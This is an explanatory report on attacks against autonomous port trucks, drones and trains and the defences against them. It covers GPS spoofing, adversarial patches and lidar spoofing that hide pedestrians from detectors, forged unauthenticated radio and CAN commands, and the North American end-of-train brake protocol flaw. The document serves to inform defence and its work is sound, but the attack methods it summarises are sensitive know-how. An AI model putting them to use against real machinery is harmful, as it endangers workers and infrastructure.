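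In 2026 the war with Iran brought widespread interference with position signals to the Persian Gulf. Interference also occurred far from any war. In *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, Haley and Goward (2026) describe the night of 29 January 2026, when seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach made radio calls about it. By September, insurers expected very large claims, according to *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF). The foundation campaigns for alternatives to GPS, so it has a reason to stress such warnings.

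These figures cover ships and do not measure how often terminal trucks are attacked. But a strong ground transmitter can affect ships tens of kilometres away, and vehicles on a quay within its range receive the same false signals. An operation against drones or missiles could therefore also stop a port's trucks or send them off course.

### Signed signals, monitoring and backups

Signed satellite signals make it harder to fake a position. The European Union declared Galileo's authentication service operational in July 2025. Each satellite adds a short cryptographic code to its data and, a little later, publishes the key for checking it. A suitable receiver can then verify that the data came from Galileo, and the key is released too late to be used to forge the earlier message.

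Galileo's authentication service authenticates the data in a signal but not the signal's arrival time, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker can therefore cause a false position by rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, since their signatures remain valid. A receiver that combines signed Galileo signals with unsigned signals from other systems can also be misled by false versions of the unsigned ones. Signatures do not protect against jamming.

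In 2012, Shepard and colleagues distinguished between signing the data and signing the underlying ranging code, and they preferred the second. The American proposals of that time would have authenticated each signal only once every five minutes. A truck at 25 kilometres an hour travels about two kilometres in that time, so a port also needs faster checks.

The EU-funded LOGIMATIC project, which combined satellite positioning with onboard sensors to automate straddle carriers, included a mechanism to detect outside interference with the positioning, according to CORDIS's *Location and navigation system combines satellites and robotics to automate port operations*. A receiver can watch for unusual signal strength, although this may miss a false signal only slightly stronger than the real one. A receiver with several antennas can also check where signals come from, because real satellites are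 spread across the sky while a single attacker's signals all come from one place. Bhatti and Humphreys considered a two-antenna version especially promising for ships, which have room for it.

A port can also install receivers at fixed, surveyed points. If one of them reports movement, it is receiving bad data, so the port can detect even a slow drift without a model of how trucks move. But these receivers only detect false signals that reach them, and an attacker close to one truck could direct a weak signal at that truck alone.

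Backups that do not use satellites offer the strongest protection because they rely on different physics. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* argues for using communication satellites and mobile phone towers. These could help a ship that has lost GPS, but a truck needs much greater accuracy. Locata's ground transmitters are designed for port vehicles, but an attacker can jam them too because they use radio. Lidar maps avoid radio jamming but work worst where the surroundings keep changing, and attackers can target the lidar itself, for example with false obstacles.

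Buried transponders are harder to attack from a distance, because an attacker would have to get onto the lane to replace or reprogram a tag. A single false tag would also conflict with its neighbours and with the wheel count. Transponders also limit drift in dead reckoning. If a truck travels at 25 kilometres an hour with a 1% wheel-sensor error and no other position source, its estimated position is off by 30 centimetres after about four seconds, and the safety controller has to add that error to its braking margin. With a tag every ten metres, the error from the same sensor would never exceed about ten centimetres.

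## How a machine detects obstacles, and how its cameras and lidar are deceived

A truck with a correct position estimate still has to detect obstacles in its lane. Its planner receives a list of detected objects, and an attacker can cause a collision by keeping a person off that list, or stop the truck by adding a false obstacle.

### From pixels and points to a list of objects

A camera image is a grid of brightness values. A neural network trained on labelled pictures proposes many boxes in this grid that might contain an object. It gives each box a class, such as person or trailer, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where several boxes overlap on one object, it keeps the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. It then matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier images to estimate how each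 object is moving.

Lowering the threshold helps the truck detect people who are far away or half hidden, but it also makes the truck brake for shadows and puddles.

A lidar gives a direction and a distance for each laser pulse that returns. Software removes the points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into objects, by how close together they lie or with another neural network. If a lidar spreads 128 scanning lines evenly over 40 degrees and takes a reading every 0.2 degrees horizontally, a person returns about 110 points at 20 metres but only about 12 at 60 metres.

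The planner can do little to correct a wrong list of obstacles. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) points out that in vision-based systems the results feed directly into planning and control with little or no human oversight, and that later stages can amplify an error.

### Why small changes mislead a detector

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a set limit, to make the model's error as large as possible:

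maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y the correct answer, f the detector and L a measure of its error. The attacker chooses the change δ, and ε limits its size.

A simplified detector shows how a small change to an image can hide a person. Suppose the person fills 10,000 pixels, and the detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of +0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. If the sum is 2, a standard conversion formula gives a confidence of 88%. An attacker then changes every pixel by 2% of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the sum. The sum falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4, and the confidence drops to 12%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the sum by only 0.04, because most of its effects cancel out. A detector can therefore work well in rain and poor light but still fail when an attacker makes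 a much fainter, calculated change.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

An attacker standing in a yard cannot edit the images from a truck's camera but can wear or put up a printed pattern, known as an adversarial patch. The pattern can be as vivid as the printer allows, so the main limit is the patch's area rather than its contrast.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that printing an adversarial patch weakens its effect, and that many earlier studies tested their patches mainly on digital images. One reason for the weakening is that fine detail blurs with distance. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, an A4 sheet is about 20 pixels wide at ten metres and seven at 30 metres. At very short range the camera may capture only part of the sheet, so *Robust adversarial patch for object detection* (2026) proposes a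 pattern that repeats at different scales. The viewing angle, sunlight, rain and folds in clothing also change what reaches the camera.

Researchers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated conditions rather than perfectly on a single image. The detector's later stages can also compensate for a disturbance in an earlier one, so the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) lowers the confidence score, shifts the box and disrupts non-maximum suppression at the same time.

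Such patterns can work outdoors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which researchers filmed a pedestrian with a phone inside a car. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet of paper, the detector reported a person with confidence above 0.9. When the pedestrian had a printed A4 pattern on the chest, the detector missed them entirely. The researchers acknowledged that they could not strictly control the background, weather, light or relative position, so part of the difference between recordings may have other causes.

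*AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against cameras mounted high above the ground, as yard cameras are. The patches succeeded 74.8% of the time against one detector from the widely used YOLO family. The method also favours patches that cause long unbroken runs of missed detections. These runs matter more to safety than the average rate of misses, because a truck that detects a person in one image out of four can still brake in time, unless the misses continue until the last second.

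### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

According to *SoK*, hiding an object from a lidar leads to a collision only if the attack continues without interruption while the object is close and the software relies mainly on lidar when it combines sensor data. A false obstacle, however, can cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans.

No older experiment came close to these conditions on a moving vehicle. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used laser light to remove real objects from lidar data at distances of up to 10 metres, and the effect weakened with distance. Its pedestrian test used a stationary vehicle. Other early tests reached 15 metres at most, and none involved a vehicle approaching faster than about 5 kilometres an hour.

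Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, raised the speed to 60 kilometres an hour. On a private road, a human-driven car with a lidar on its roof approached a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane, while a roadside device aimed laser pulses at the lidar from up to 110 metres away. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian in all readings between 70 and 30 metres and in 96% of those between 30 and 20 metres. The paper gives 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

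A terminal truck is slower, and with the same brakes would need about 3.5 metres to brake from 25 kilometres an hour, plus seven metres for each second of reaction time. It would therefore have to detect a pedestrian from roughly 10 to 20 metres away, where the attack hid the pedestrian in only 76–78% of readings at 20 and 30 kilometres an hour. The truck would take about 1.4 seconds to get from 20 metres away to 10, enough for 14 scans, and would detect the person in about three of them. That might be enough to trigger the brakes, unless the detections come too late or the software requires several in a row.

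The attack also worked less well on a lidar that recognises its own pulses by a simple code in their timing. Sato and colleagues adapted their method to this lidar and hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian in 50% of readings with the attack and 51% without it, so the experiment shows no effect at that distance.

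They then tested a vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped seven metres before an inflatable model car. Under attack, it failed to detect the model car and drove into it at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. In another test, at 15 kilometres an hour, the vehicle stopped for a wall that existed only in the lidar data and stood still for as long as the attack continued. Creating the false wall required a lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and many newer lidars randomise theirs.

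All these tests used a straight, flat road and a lidar whose height the attackers knew. Terminal lanes are also flat, and trucks of the same model carry their lidar at the same height. But container stacks limit the line of sight, and a truck that turns often is harder to follow with a beam.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) showed that mirrors can make a lidar detect false objects or miss real ones, without any laser. They measured the effect in controlled tests with real mirrors, then used the measurements to simulate attacks. The simulated attacks disrupted Autoware's object detection and triggered hazardous driving. A mirror placed on purpose and a polished tank container can produce the same error. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about hostile laser pulses and unlucky reflections in *From bits to atoms*. An accident investigator may therefore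 find it hard to tell an attack from an accidental reflection.

### Drones and trains

Some drones follow a person by camera. They judge their distance from the size of the box that the tracking software draws around the person, and fly closer when the box shrinks. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the software draw a much smaller box. For safety, an operator carried the drone in the tests and walked forward until the box returned to its original size. From seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, the best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre every time, on both models they tried, when the researchers had full knowledge of the tracking software.

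Xie and colleagues also tested the attack on three commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir without knowing the drones' software. In their demonstrations, the drones were captured or crashed. A port drone that flies a stored inspection route doesn't track people in this way, but one that follows intruders might.

*Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera mount. In bench and flight trials, attempts to make the tracking software switch to the wrong target succeeded 79.1% of the time on average, and attempts to disable tracking altogether succeeded 95.5% of the time. Background noise made the attack harder in real surroundings.

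There seems to be no published physical attack on obstacle detection for trains, so the evidence is indirect. Trains need to detect obstacles much further away than trucks do. At 300 metres, the lidar in the earlier example would return on average less than one point from a person. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) concludes that camera-based detection can make driverless freight trains adequately safe if each train combines at least three independent detection modules. That calculation covers accidental errors. If the modules' networks were trained on similar images, they share a cause of failure, and one pattern on the track may mislead all three. The study advises checking the networks for adversarial examples first.

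A simpler program can also check a network's results while the train is running. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) tried this for railway signs, but it left much of the perception system unverified and deferred obstacle detection to future work.

### Training on attacks and checking over time

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled images of attacks to a detector's training data. It helps mainly against attacks that resemble those in training, and it often makes the detector slightly worse on ordinary images. A port would also have to repeat the training as new attacks appear.

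Other defences look for the patch itself. *SpaNN* (2025), partly funded by a railway research group at KTH in Stockholm, can search for several patches in one image. Attackers can adapt to such tools, and the patches in *AdvSerial* resisted the patch detector NapGuard.

Software can check for consistency over time, because real objects do not vanish or change shape from one image to the next. If it keeps a detected object in memory for a second or two, an attacker must hide the object from the start, or for longer than the memory lasts. But the software also keeps false objects in memory, so a brief deception stops the truck for longer.

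Xie and colleagues tested how well such checks detect a careful attacker. One check raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against their basic pattern. When they redesigned the pattern so that the false box moved and changed shape like a real pedestrian, the rate fell to 2.8%. A stricter check still raised an alarm in 52.4% of cases, but it also did so for an ordinary umbrella in 66.3% of cases, which would make it impractical for a port in a rainy country.

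### Cross-checking unlike sensors

A printed pattern does not change the distance a lidar measures, and a laser aimed at a lidar leaves the camera's view of a person largely unchanged. Comparing camera and lidar readings should therefore expose many attacks, but how much this helps depends on what the truck does when the readings differ.

If the truck brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to deceive both to hide a person but only one to stop the truck. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, the attacker needs to deceive only one to hide a person. With three different types of sensor and a majority vote, the attacker has to deceive two to hide a person or to stop the truck.

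Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) report the most detailed maritime test in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*. They recorded camera images, radar and AIS signals (the identity and position reports that ships broadcast) from an uncrewed boat near Plymouth. Separate detectors found objects in each source. Three checks then tested whether the other sensors had detected the same object, whether the positions matched, and whether details such as the ship's size agreed. For example, an AIS report of an oil tanker should not match a radar echo the size of a buoy.

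Each check raises or lowers the object's confidence by a fixed amount:

final confidence = original confidence ± adjustment 1 ± adjustment 2 ± adjustment 3, kept between 0 and 1

If a false ship starts with a confidence of 0.5 and fails three checks worth 0.2 each, the sum is −0.1, so its final confidence is 0.

Walter and colleagues added attacks to the recorded data and measured the loss, which is the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the truth. A lower loss is better, and 0 means the system assigned no confidence to the false object.

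| Test | Loss without cross-checks | Loss with cross-checks | Loss with the best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Small changes across the image | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false radar or AIS contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | not tested |
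| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | not tested |

Cross-checking worked perfectly when the attacker deceived one source, because no other sensor confirmed the false object. It was much less effective against several false contacts, probably because some of them confirmed each other. The small image changes targeted the radar and AIS detectors together, which may explain why cross-checking helped less against them too. Image compression did better in that test by smoothing away the changes, but it can also erase a distant buoy or boat.

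The checks increased the average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, although Walter and colleagues had not optimised their program. A truck at 25 kilometres an hour would travel about 1.9 metres during processing instead of 0.7.

The study tested only attacks that create false objects, not attacks that hide real ones. This matters for a port because the system largely disregarded large objects that the camera detected within radar range but the radar did not. If a truck used the same rule with lidar instead of radar, an attacker who hid a pedestrian from the lidar would also cause the truck to give little weight to the camera's detection of that pedestrian. A safer design would lower confidence in the detection only for decisions such as rerouting, and would still slow the truck when only one sensor detects a person.

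Attackers can also make false lidar data agree with the camera image. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points in line with a real vehicle can fit the image even if they put the vehicle at the wrong distance. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* describes a 2022 attack that placed its points carefully to pass the comparison with the camera. For this reason, Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, look for signs of spoofing in the laser signal instead of in the scene reconstructed from it.

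Adding more lidars of the same kind helps little, because often only one of them covers each part of the scene. Stronger codes in the pulses would help, but Sato and colleagues note that they need more laser energy, which eye safety limits. They also suggest that software could recognise the scattered points their attack leaves and slow the vehicle. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) detected spoofing of lidar used for positioning by comparing its readings with those of inertial sensors. Some machines also carry a separate scanner certified for detecting people, which belongs to the safety controller.

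### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's answer for a given input. Unlike a test against known attacks, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain one. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the model's most frequent answer. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a person in this part of the image?", the guaranteed radius is:

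R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the same answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. R limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and agreement of 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The guaranteed limit of 0.58 is tiny compared with the change a printed patch can make. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values. If it changes each by half the brightness range, the total change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 75 times the limit. A total change of 0.58 spread evenly over the same patch would alter each value by less than 1% of the range, which a person would hardly notice.

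The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of noisy copies would agree, the software must test about 300 copies and get the same answer from all of them. At ten images a second, the model must run about 3,000 times a second for each part of the image. Noise this strong also hides distant people, so the model loses accuracy at long range, where a truck most needs early warning.

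Certificates made for patches assume a limit on the patch's area instead. The software runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part covered, so that at least one copy contains none of the patch. If the detector can still find the person in that copy, the patch cannot hide them. This works better against a small patch beside a person than against a large one on the person's chest, because covering the chest also removes much of what the detector uses to recognize the person.

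### Whether laboratory attacks work at real sites

Most of these attacks depend on a particular model, which is the main reason to doubt that they threaten a working port. *FlyTrap*'s best patterns scored 53.6% on average in digital tests against the tracking models they were made for, but only 4.0% against other models. A simpler pattern that resembled a standing person did better against other models, scoring 13.1%.

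Commercial systems have proved harder still to deceive. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 tests (6.67%), against an average success rate of 51.6% in the original studies. One reason was that some cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so an attacker has to hide it from every position along the approach.

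But the 6.67% success rate is an average across many combinations of attack and car, and the results varied widely. Some attacks succeeded every time against certain functions. A given truck may therefore resist a pattern every time or fail every time, and its operator cannot know which without testing that truck.

Attacks are also getting better at transferring to detectors they weren't designed for. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026) design each pattern against several detectors at once, so that it exploits weaknesses the detectors share. The commercial drones in *FlyTrap* were vulnerable even though transfer scores between known models were low. Lidar spoofing depends less on the detection software because it removes points before the software receives them, but it does depend on the type of lidar.

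An attacker has less need for a pattern that transfers between models when the target is a port fleet. Someone who obtains one truck's software, or its supplier's test version, can develop a pattern for that exact model and use it on every truck that runs the same version. A haulier who visits regularly could also try different patterns and watch which ones make a truck brake. Patterns that hide a person would be harder to test this way, because a failed attempt looks the same as a truck stopping normally.

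## Commands sent by radio and over onboard networks

An attacker who can send commands to a machine does not need to spoof its sensors. On many machines, the brake controller cannot check who sent a command, so it will release the brakes on an attacker's command.

### From the control room to the brakes

When a remote operator takes over a terminal truck and presses the brake pedal on the control desk, the command travels over the port's wired network to a 5G antenna, by radio to a modem in the truck, and then to the truck's main computer. That computer sends it over the truck's internal network, or bus, to the unit that controls the brakes. A job order from the dispatch system takes the same route as far as the main computer.

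Private 5G protects the radio part of this route. Each modem has a SIM card with a secret key, which the modem and the network use to prove their identities to each other. The network can also encrypt the traffic and detect alterations, although the 5G standards let its operator switch off both protections for user data. But an intruder on the wired network behind the antenna can send a command that the 5G network delivers like any other, because the SIM card authenticates only the modem, not the person or program that issued the command.

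Inside the main computer, messages pass between the programs that detect objects, plan and steer. Many robots handle these messages with ROS 2, a free set of software libraries and tools. According to *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), ROS 2 is common in warehouse logistics, and Autoware, the driving system that researchers deceived in the lidar experiments, runs on it.

The bus is usually a CAN bus, which carmakers introduced in the 1980s. A CAN message has a label for its content, such as brake pressure, but no proof of who sent it, and any unit on the bus can use any label. This was reasonable while the bus had no outside connection. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile phone network to get into a Jeep's entertainment system, reached the bus from there, and interfered with the transmission and brakes. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

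Many cranes and drones receive commands over a single radio link from a handset to a receiver on the machine, so the protocol on that link has to provide all the protection.

### Why a checksum does not authenticate a command

In nearly every protocol, the sender computes a short number, called a checksum, from the message's content and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the results differ.

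Suppose a command consists of the digits 1 7 0 4, meaning that truck 17 should brake at level 4, and the checksum is the last digit of their sum. The sum is 12, so the sender appends a 2. If interference turns the 4 into a 6, the receiver computes a 4 instead of a 2 and discards the message. But an attacker who wants the truck to release its brakes can send 1 7 0 0 with the correct checksum, 8.

Real checksums detect errors far better. A 16-bit checksum lets through only about one in 65,536 randomly garbled messages. But an attacker can forge messages that always pass, because the method for computing the checksum is either public or can be worked out from recorded messages.

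### What an authenticated command needs

A message authentication code replaces the public method with one that needs a secret key:

tag = MAC(k, m)

Here m is the command and k is a key that only the sender and the receiver have. The sender attaches the tag to the command, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. Someone without the key cannot compute the tag for a new or altered command and has to guess it, with a chance of success that depends on the tag's length.

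| Tag length | Chance that one guess works | Average time to succeed at ten guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 in 256 | 26 seconds |
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | 1.8 hours |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 14 years |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 billion billion | 58 billion years |

The receiver can also raise an alarm after a few wrong tags. Short tags are tempting on old radio links and the CAN bus, where messages have little spare room.

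A tag does not stop an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again, which is known as a replay. The sender therefore numbers its commands and includes the number in the computation, together with the identity of the machine, so that a command for one truck does not work on another:

tag = MAC(k, machine, counter, time, m)

The receiver accepts a command only if the command's counter is higher than that of the last command it accepted. It has to tolerate gaps in the count, because radio links lose messages, and store the last accepted number even when switched off.

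The formula includes the time because an attacker may block a command on its way to the truck and deliver it later, while its counter is still higher than any the truck has accepted. If the truck rejects commands more than half a second old, it can travel at most about 3.5 metres at 25 kilometres an hour before a delayed command expires. The truck's clock must agree with the clock in the operator's system for this to work. Many machines take their time from navigation satellites, so a false satellite signal can make a truck reject genuine commands. To avoid depending on clocks, the truck can send a fresh random number that the operator's system must include in its next command, but this requires an extra exchange of messages.

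Keys also need to be renewed. At ten commands a second, a 16-bit counter returns to zero after 1.8 hours, and old recorded commands become valid again unless the key has changed. Systems therefore use a long-term key only to agree on a new session key for each shift or connection. During the change, the truck should accept the old key until a command with the new one arrives, or one lost message could lock the operator out.

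A port should also give each truck its own key. If all 100 trucks in a fleet shared one key, a thief who extracted it from a scrapped truck could command the other 99. Even a well-protected key identifies only the device, so attestation is needed to show which software the device is running.

Encryption alone does not reliably stop an attacker from changing or replaying commands. Many ciphers combine each bit of the message with a bit of a secret sequence, so changing one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted one. An attacker who knows where the speed is in a command can turn 5 kilometres an hour (00000101) into 21 (00010101) by changing a single bit, without the key. An encrypted checksum often fails to expose the change, because the attacker can calculate which of its bits to change too. A replayed encrypted command also decrypts correctly. Modern systems use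 authenticated encryption, which hides the content and adds a tag. The tag matters much more than secrecy for a brake command, but these systems still need the counter and the time.

### Crane remote controls and drone links

In January 2019 the security company Trend Micro published tests of industrial radio remote controls, including the kind operators use to move cranes from the ground. It found weaknesses in products from all seven manufacturers it tested. Its researchers replayed recorded commands, forged new ones and, with permission, moved full-size cranes at working sites. They could also switch a machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop, which is dangerous because people may approach a stopped crane.

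Controls from Telecrane, Saga and Hetronic accepted replayed commands. US government advisories list corrected firmware, but the owner still has to update every unit. The tests covered handheld controls, so they do not measure the security of the network links to remote-controlled gantry cranes, such as those at Altenwerder.

Many drones with open-source autopilots use the MAVLink protocol. Its first version protected messages only with a checksum. In 2018, researchers at the South Korean institute DGIST showed that an attacker could exploit the protocol's weaknesses to disable a drone's ongoing mission. MAVLink 2 can use a secret key to sign messages, adding a 48-bit tag and a timestamp to each. This protects against forged and replayed messages but does not encrypt them. Signing is optional, so a buyer who sees "MAVLink 2" in a specification still has to ask whether the supplier has switched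 signing on and whether the drone rejects unsigned commands.

Commercial drones with closed protocols have flaws too. In 2023 researchers in Bochum and Saarbrücken reported 16 flaws in drones from DJI, the largest manufacturer. They could trigger 14 of these through the operator's smartphone and crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed them all. A message authentication code on the radio link would not have stopped an attack through the phone, because the phone is a legitimate part of the control system.

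### Security in ROS 2

The original ROS had no built-in security. According to *Securing Swarms* (2025), later attempts to add it were too poorly developed and maintained to be adequate. ROS 2 sends its messages through DDS, an industrial standard for exchanging data between programs, which has a security extension. Robot developers can use this extension through a set of tools called SROS 2, which gives each program a certificate, limits which kinds of message it may send or receive, and encrypts the traffic. With these limits, a hijacked camera program can't issue steering commands. But developers have to switch SROS 2 on, and without it any program that can reach the network can send and receive messages.

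*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that Deng and colleagues found three design flaws in SROS 2 itself in 2022 that let a program keep access it should no longer have. This is a failure of key management. If a port withdraws a contractor's permissions but the contractor's program can still send messages, those messages will still carry correct tags.

The same survey describes an attack on the tool that creates the keys. A tampered copy of the tool sends the keys to the attacker, who can then impersonate any program whose key has leaked. The encryption and access rules do not prevent this.

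The security company Alias Robotics found about 15 significant flaws in DDS products, and most of the suppliers released corrected versions. According to the survey, the company also found more than 643 DDS services in 34 countries that anyone could reach from the internet. The count does not show how many of these controlled a machine, but there is no reason for programs that steer or brake to be reachable from the internet.

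SROS 2 protects a message only after a program has submitted it for sending. *Seeing is Not Believing* points out that SROS 2 does not verify that the data match the robot's physical surroundings. If a laser has hidden a pedestrian from the lidar, SROS 2 delivers the incorrect object list unaltered and with a valid authentication tag.

### The North American end-of-train device

The longest-running dispute over an unauthenticated command concerns the end-of-train device, a box on the last car of American freight trains. Railways introduced it in the 1980s to replace the caboose, the rear car where part of the crew rode. The device measures the air pressure in the brake pipe and radios the reading to a head-of-train device in the locomotive. The driver can also send a command back to apply the brakes from the rear.

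That command has a safety purpose. The brake pipe runs the length of the train, and a drop in its pressure applies the brakes on each car. The drop travels no faster than sound, so it takes at least seven seconds to get from the locomotive to the end of a 2.4-kilometre train. Releasing air at both ends roughly halves the time and also brakes the cars behind a blockage in the pipe. In February 1996 a freight train with such a blockage and no working radio link to its rear brakes ran away down California's Cajon Pass, and two of its crew died.

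The messages between the two devices carry a BCH checksum, which Gizmodo describes as a way to detect errors or interference, but they have no secret key. According to TechRadar, restrictions on the radio frequencies made interference unlikely in the 1980s, but cheap programmable radios have since removed that protection.

Neil Smith, a security researcher, found the weakness in 2012 and reported it to the US government. He later learned that somebody had reported it in 2005 to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry body that maintains the protocol. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Smith and the government's industrial security team spent several years trying to get the AAR to fix the problem, and that the AAR wanted proof from the real world and not just a laboratory. But according to TechRadar, the AAR denied access to operational sites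 where Smith could have provided that proof.

In 2016 the *Boston Review* published an article on Smith's findings, which the AAR called inaccurate. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the AAR's head of security argued at the time that no "cyber-driven derailment" had happened outside testing. The absence of past attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. Eric Reuter found the flaw independently and presented technical details at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2018.

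Smith submitted his findings again in 2024. The devices and protocol were still in daily use, but by his account, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the AAR's director of information security replied that they were at the "end of life" and that the association would do nothing.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on the flaw (CVE-2025-1727) on 10 July 2025. The latest update, CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), covers every version of the protocol and lists devices from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS Electronics. It rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10 on version 3 of the standard scale and 7.2 on version 4. CISA warned that an attacker could send brake commands to the rear device, which might stop the train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

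The evidence is stronger for a forged stop command than for brake failure or derailment, because the rear device is designed to stop the train. Nobody has publicly shown either of the other two outcomes on a real train. Smith also claims that an attacker could shut down the whole national railway with equipment that costs less than $500. But a transmitter affects only trains within its range, and the country has about 140,000 miles of track. As CISA's Chris Butera pointed out, a widespread attack would need many people in many places.

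Butera also said that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment. These requirements are easier to meet than this suggests, because public roads cross and run beside the tracks, Reuter's talk has been public since 2018, and CISA's advisory describes the attack's complexity as low. The advisory calls the flaw "not exploitable remotely", but Siemens explains that this refers to attacks over the internet and that an attacker within radio range can exploit it.

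CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw when it last revised the advisory in September 2025. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists the estimated chance of exploitation as below 1%. That estimate comes from a general model trained largely on attacks on computer networks, so it is a poor guide to railway radio. Attackers have used unauthenticated radio commands against trains elsewhere, as in Poland in 2023, when false stop commands halted about 20 trains.

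CISA recommended firewalls and virtual private networks, which protect a railway's computers but cannot block a radio message sent straight to the rear device. CyberInsider also suggests logging unusual brake commands, which is more relevant but records an attack without preventing it. Siemens plans no software fix for existing devices because the weakness is in the standard that all manufacturers follow.

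The remedy is therefore new equipment. In April 2025 the AAR chose the IEEE 802.16t radio protocol for the next generation of devices. Ondas (2025), the company that led its development, estimated that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 rear devices would need upgrades, beginning in 2026. In its announcement, the company promised better security over the air but did not explain how the devices would authenticate commands or manage keys. In a July 2025 statement quoted in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, the AAR also referred to secure next-generation devices but gave no date.

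The schedule has since slipped. In March 2026, Ondas (2026) expected complete specifications by the end of the year and the first products in 2027. On that timetable, the railways will still be using the old devices at the end of 2026. Smith expects the full change to take five to seven years and cost $7–10 billion, so if it starts in 2027, it would finish between 2032 and 2034. His cost estimate comes to at least $100,000 for each of the 70,000 devices, which seems too high unless it includes a lot of other work.

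### Why old protocols stay in use

Railway and port equipment stays in service for decades, and a radio protocol stays in use until the last machine that depends on it is retired. The end-of-train protocol is about 40 years old. Its designers had little computing power or radio capacity to spare for authentication tags, and their devices have no secure place to store a key.

Replacement is slower still because the equipment must work across railways. American railways exchange locomotives and cars, so any head-of-train device may have to work with any rear device. The 25,000 head-of-train devices and 45,000 rear devices form more than 1.1 billion possible pairs, too many to give each pair its own key in advance. With certificates, each device needs only one private key and a certificate signed by an authority that all railways trust, and two devices that have never been paired before can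 establish a session key. But the railways then need a body to issue and replace certificates and to withdraw those of stolen devices.

During the transition, new devices may also have to accept the old protocol. If they do, an attacker can still use it, so a new rear device is little better protected until the railway can switch the old protocol off.

Railway engineers also have a safety reason to be cautious about key checks, because a failed check could block a brake command that the driver needs. Suppose each of the 45,000 rear devices receives one genuine emergency command every ten years, or 4,500 a year in total. If expired or mismatched keys blocked one in 1,000, four or five emergency commands a year would fail at the rear. Most of those trains would still stop with the brakes applied from the locomotive, but a train with a blocked brake pipe might not. Since there are no known attacks,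 key checks can seem to add more risk than they remove.

Designers can reduce this risk by having the devices agree on their key during the brake test that crews already do before departure, so that a mismatch shows up in the yard instead of on a mountain. The key should then stay valid until the end of the journey, however long that takes. Accepting unauthenticated stop commands would also avoid the problem, but it would let in the false commands that CISA warned about.

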